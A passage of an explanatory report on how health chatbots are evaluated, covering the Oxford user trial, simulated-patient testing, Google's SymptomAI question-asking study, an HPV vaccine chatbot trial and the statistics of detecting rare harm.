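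The models were much worse at judging urgency. Given the full scenario, they chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models were right 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Perfect communication between users and models would therefore have raised users' accuracy by only about 12 points, compared with 60 for naming the condition.

Many people also want to know how urgent their problem is. In a KFF poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

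### Where the information was lost

The rate of naming a relevant condition appears to have fallen in two steps of similar size. It was about 29 points lower in GPT-4o's conversations with participants than when models were given the full scenario, and another 31 points lower in the participants' final answers. This split is rough because the 94.9% for the full scenario is an average over three models. Even if every participant who named a relevant condition had learned it from the chatbot, only about half of those who were shown one used it.

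One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, caused vomiting and seemed to follow takeaway meals. The participant didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the final answer. Gallstone pain is typically in the upper abdomen, often on the right, so asking where it hurt would have been an obvious next step.

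A doctor who graded only this exchange might well approve the reply, since indigestion is a reasonable guess from what the participant wrote. Someone would notice the mistake only by comparing the final answer with the full scenario.

GPT-4o gave two participants opposite advice about the student's headache, in conversations printed in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant described a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and pain from light. GPT-4o said it might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant also mentioned the stiff neck and pain from light, but wrote that the headache was sudden and the worst ever. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room.

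Bean's explanation was that "very small words make very big differences". Sudden onset is a real warning sign, so the replies should differ somewhat. But GPT-4o's warning to the second participant also listed the stiff neck and sensitivity to light as reasons for alarm. The first participant had reported both, which gave the chatbot enough information to at least ask a question. The same message might have received a better reply on another try, so two conversations can't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

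According to The Star, the researchers attributed about half of the mistakes to users, who hadn't entered enough information or the most relevant symptoms. The chatbot, like the voice assistants, could have asked for the missing information.

The second loss, between the chatbot's reply and the final answer, is harder to explain. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Longer replies can make this worse. *CARE-Bench* criticises answers that combine self-care, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a lay reader can't easily see what to do now. A HealthBench-style rubric could give such an answer points for each part.

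### Simulated patients

Trials with people are slow, so many developers have another LLM play the user. The Oxford team also gave an LLM each scenario and told it to act as the patient, write short messages in everyday language, and add no symptoms or medical knowledge of its own. After talking to the same chatbots, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

That is at least 26 points higher than the result for real people. A developer who had tested only with simulated patients would have thought that chatbots beat the control group's 47.0%, when real people using them did worse.

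Studies outside medicine give some idea of how simulated users differ from people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people, and used polite expressions about twice as often. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people. The simulators gave more positive feedback, and more capable LLMs were not necessarily more realistic. Using a newer model to play the patient may therefore not remove these differences.

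Simulation can still catch failures before they affect real patients. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes simulated tests of chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India that advise people how urgently they need care. Local teams checked the simulated users, which the developers based on real conversations. But the developers warn that real conversations are longer and more varied, and that someone must keep monitoring the chatbots after launch.

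The scoring was also open to dispute. A chatbot in Kenya sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluators described this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.

### Invented illnesses and old models

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, objected that people may talk about made-up scenarios differently from their own health. Someone with a real pain in the side can feel where it is and doesn't have to remember to copy this from a text. But a person in severe pain may write a worse message than a calm volunteer. The 34.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often real patients would be right. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, because both groups worked from the same scenarios.

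The Decoder adds that the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces. The companies' own apps may behave differently, for instance if they include instructions for the model to ask more questions.

The age of the models is a more serious objection. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times*, whose article The Star reprinted, that current models are much better at health questions and that ChatGPT is now about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions are the right thing to improve, but the figure means little without a starting rate, because the rise could be from 2% to 12% of conversations or from 15% to 90%.

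Better medical knowledge alone would probably have helped little. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, pointed out that the models already named the right condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. But they didn't draw out the user's story as a doctor would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the one they finally accepted.

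In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots also benefit from asking questions. They assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five chatbot styles, all built on Google's Gemini. In one style, the user led the conversation. In the other four, the chatbot asked for more information, using either standard medical questions or ones it chose itself.

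Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and clinicians checked 517 of these cases. The chatbot's list of five possible conditions included the reported diagnosis 78% of the time with the standard questions and 72% with its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the four interviewing styles were about 28% more accurate than user-led conversations. If that is a relative increase, the user-led conversations were right about 59% of the time.

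This is good evidence that chatbots can reduce the loss that occurred in the gallstones conversation. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user believed or did after reading it, so their study provides no evidence about the other loss. SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions.

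No one appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with models from 2026, so it is still unknown whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than with a search engine. More data from real users may be coming. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) reports that Apple released a study app on 15 November. Apple says the app will answer health questions only from trusted medical research.

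### A vaccine chatbot against a page of text

A chatbot may be more useful to people who already know their question, as many parents who are hesitant about a vaccine do. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial on the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. The trial included 1,297 parents from the United States, Canada and the UK whose children were eligible for the vaccine but were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status.

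Some parents received no message. Others spent at least three minutes with official information from their own country, such as a text from the CDC or Britain's National Health Service. The rest talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for three minutes about the concern they had rated highest in a survey. The official texts were 589 to 680 words long, according to a copy of the trial's registration on BiotechHunter. Most adults can read that many words in about three minutes, but a three-minute chat allows only a few exchanges.

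Immediately afterward, parents in the chatbot and text groups were more willing to vaccinate than those who received no message. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) reports that the official text produced the largest increase, but TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* describes the text and the chatbot as about equally effective. The text and the conversational chatbot still had an effect at 15 days, but only the text did at 45 days.

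The last result doesn't prove that the text was better than the chatbot at 45 days, because two effects can be nearly the same size even when only one is large enough to detect. But there is no sign that the chatbot was better, and the text is easier to check and can't give a parent an unexpected answer. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," the trial's senior author, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026).

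COVID-19 vaccine chatbots need the same comparison. The 20% shift towards vaccination that VIRA's developers cite doesn't by itself show whether a leaflet would have done as well or whether the change lasted. The HPV result may not apply to a new vaccine, because official texts can go out of date within weeks during an epidemic.

Neither the chatbot nor the text increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child within 45 days. Forty-five days is a short time to arrange an appointment, and UK schools give most HPV vaccinations on set dates. Still, intention is a weak substitute for vaccination, which matters more to a health service. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports better results from another trial, in which a chatbot for parents increased HPV vaccine uptake among middle-school girls.

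### Decisions, health and rare harm

The Oxford trial measured the result of a whole conversation, including what people left out and what they ignored. Graders who see only the chatbot's answer can't measure either. Asking users for their opinion doesn't measure them either, because people can be pleased with bad advice.

Expert grades and users' opinions may not agree. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) collected clinicians' grades and users' ratings for 866 conversations between 802 US adults and Google chatbots that helped them prepare to see a doctor. A chatbot with a structured workflow scored higher than a simpler one on both measures, but the grades and ratings were not significantly correlated. Part of the reason may be that medical safety scores were high for every version of the chatbot, so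 they varied too little to correlate strongly with users' ratings.

User trials need many participants, as the 77-person experiment on the Jennifer chatbot showed, and companies have often replaced the models by the time the results appear. Grading can cover thousands of answers from a new model within days. It is also better at finding which sentence was wrong, whereas a trial may show only that people made bad decisions.

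Neither method measures whether anyone's health improved. Nobody in the Oxford trial was ill, so their decisions could not affect their health. The doctors' panel had judged in advance which decision was best, but that judgement is only a prediction of what would happen to a patient. SymptomAI involved people with real symptoms, but only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional. That group might leave out people who were wrongly reassured and stayed at home, or who became too ill to answer a survey two weeks later.

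Rare harm is harder still to detect. Suppose that bad advice seriously injures one user in 10,000. The chance that a trial with $n$ users sees no such case is

$$P(\text{none}) = \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

If an injury affects one in 10,000 chatbot users, a trial with 1,298 real patients who all used a chatbot would have an 88% chance of including no cases. A 95% chance of including at least one would require about 30,000 users. Showing that a chatbot had doubled the rate of the injury, from one in 10,000 to two, would take roughly 235,000 people in each group by the usual statistical standards. No trial of that size is likely, so evidence of this kind of harm would have to come from monitoring chatbots in use and linking conversations to medical records, with the users' consent.
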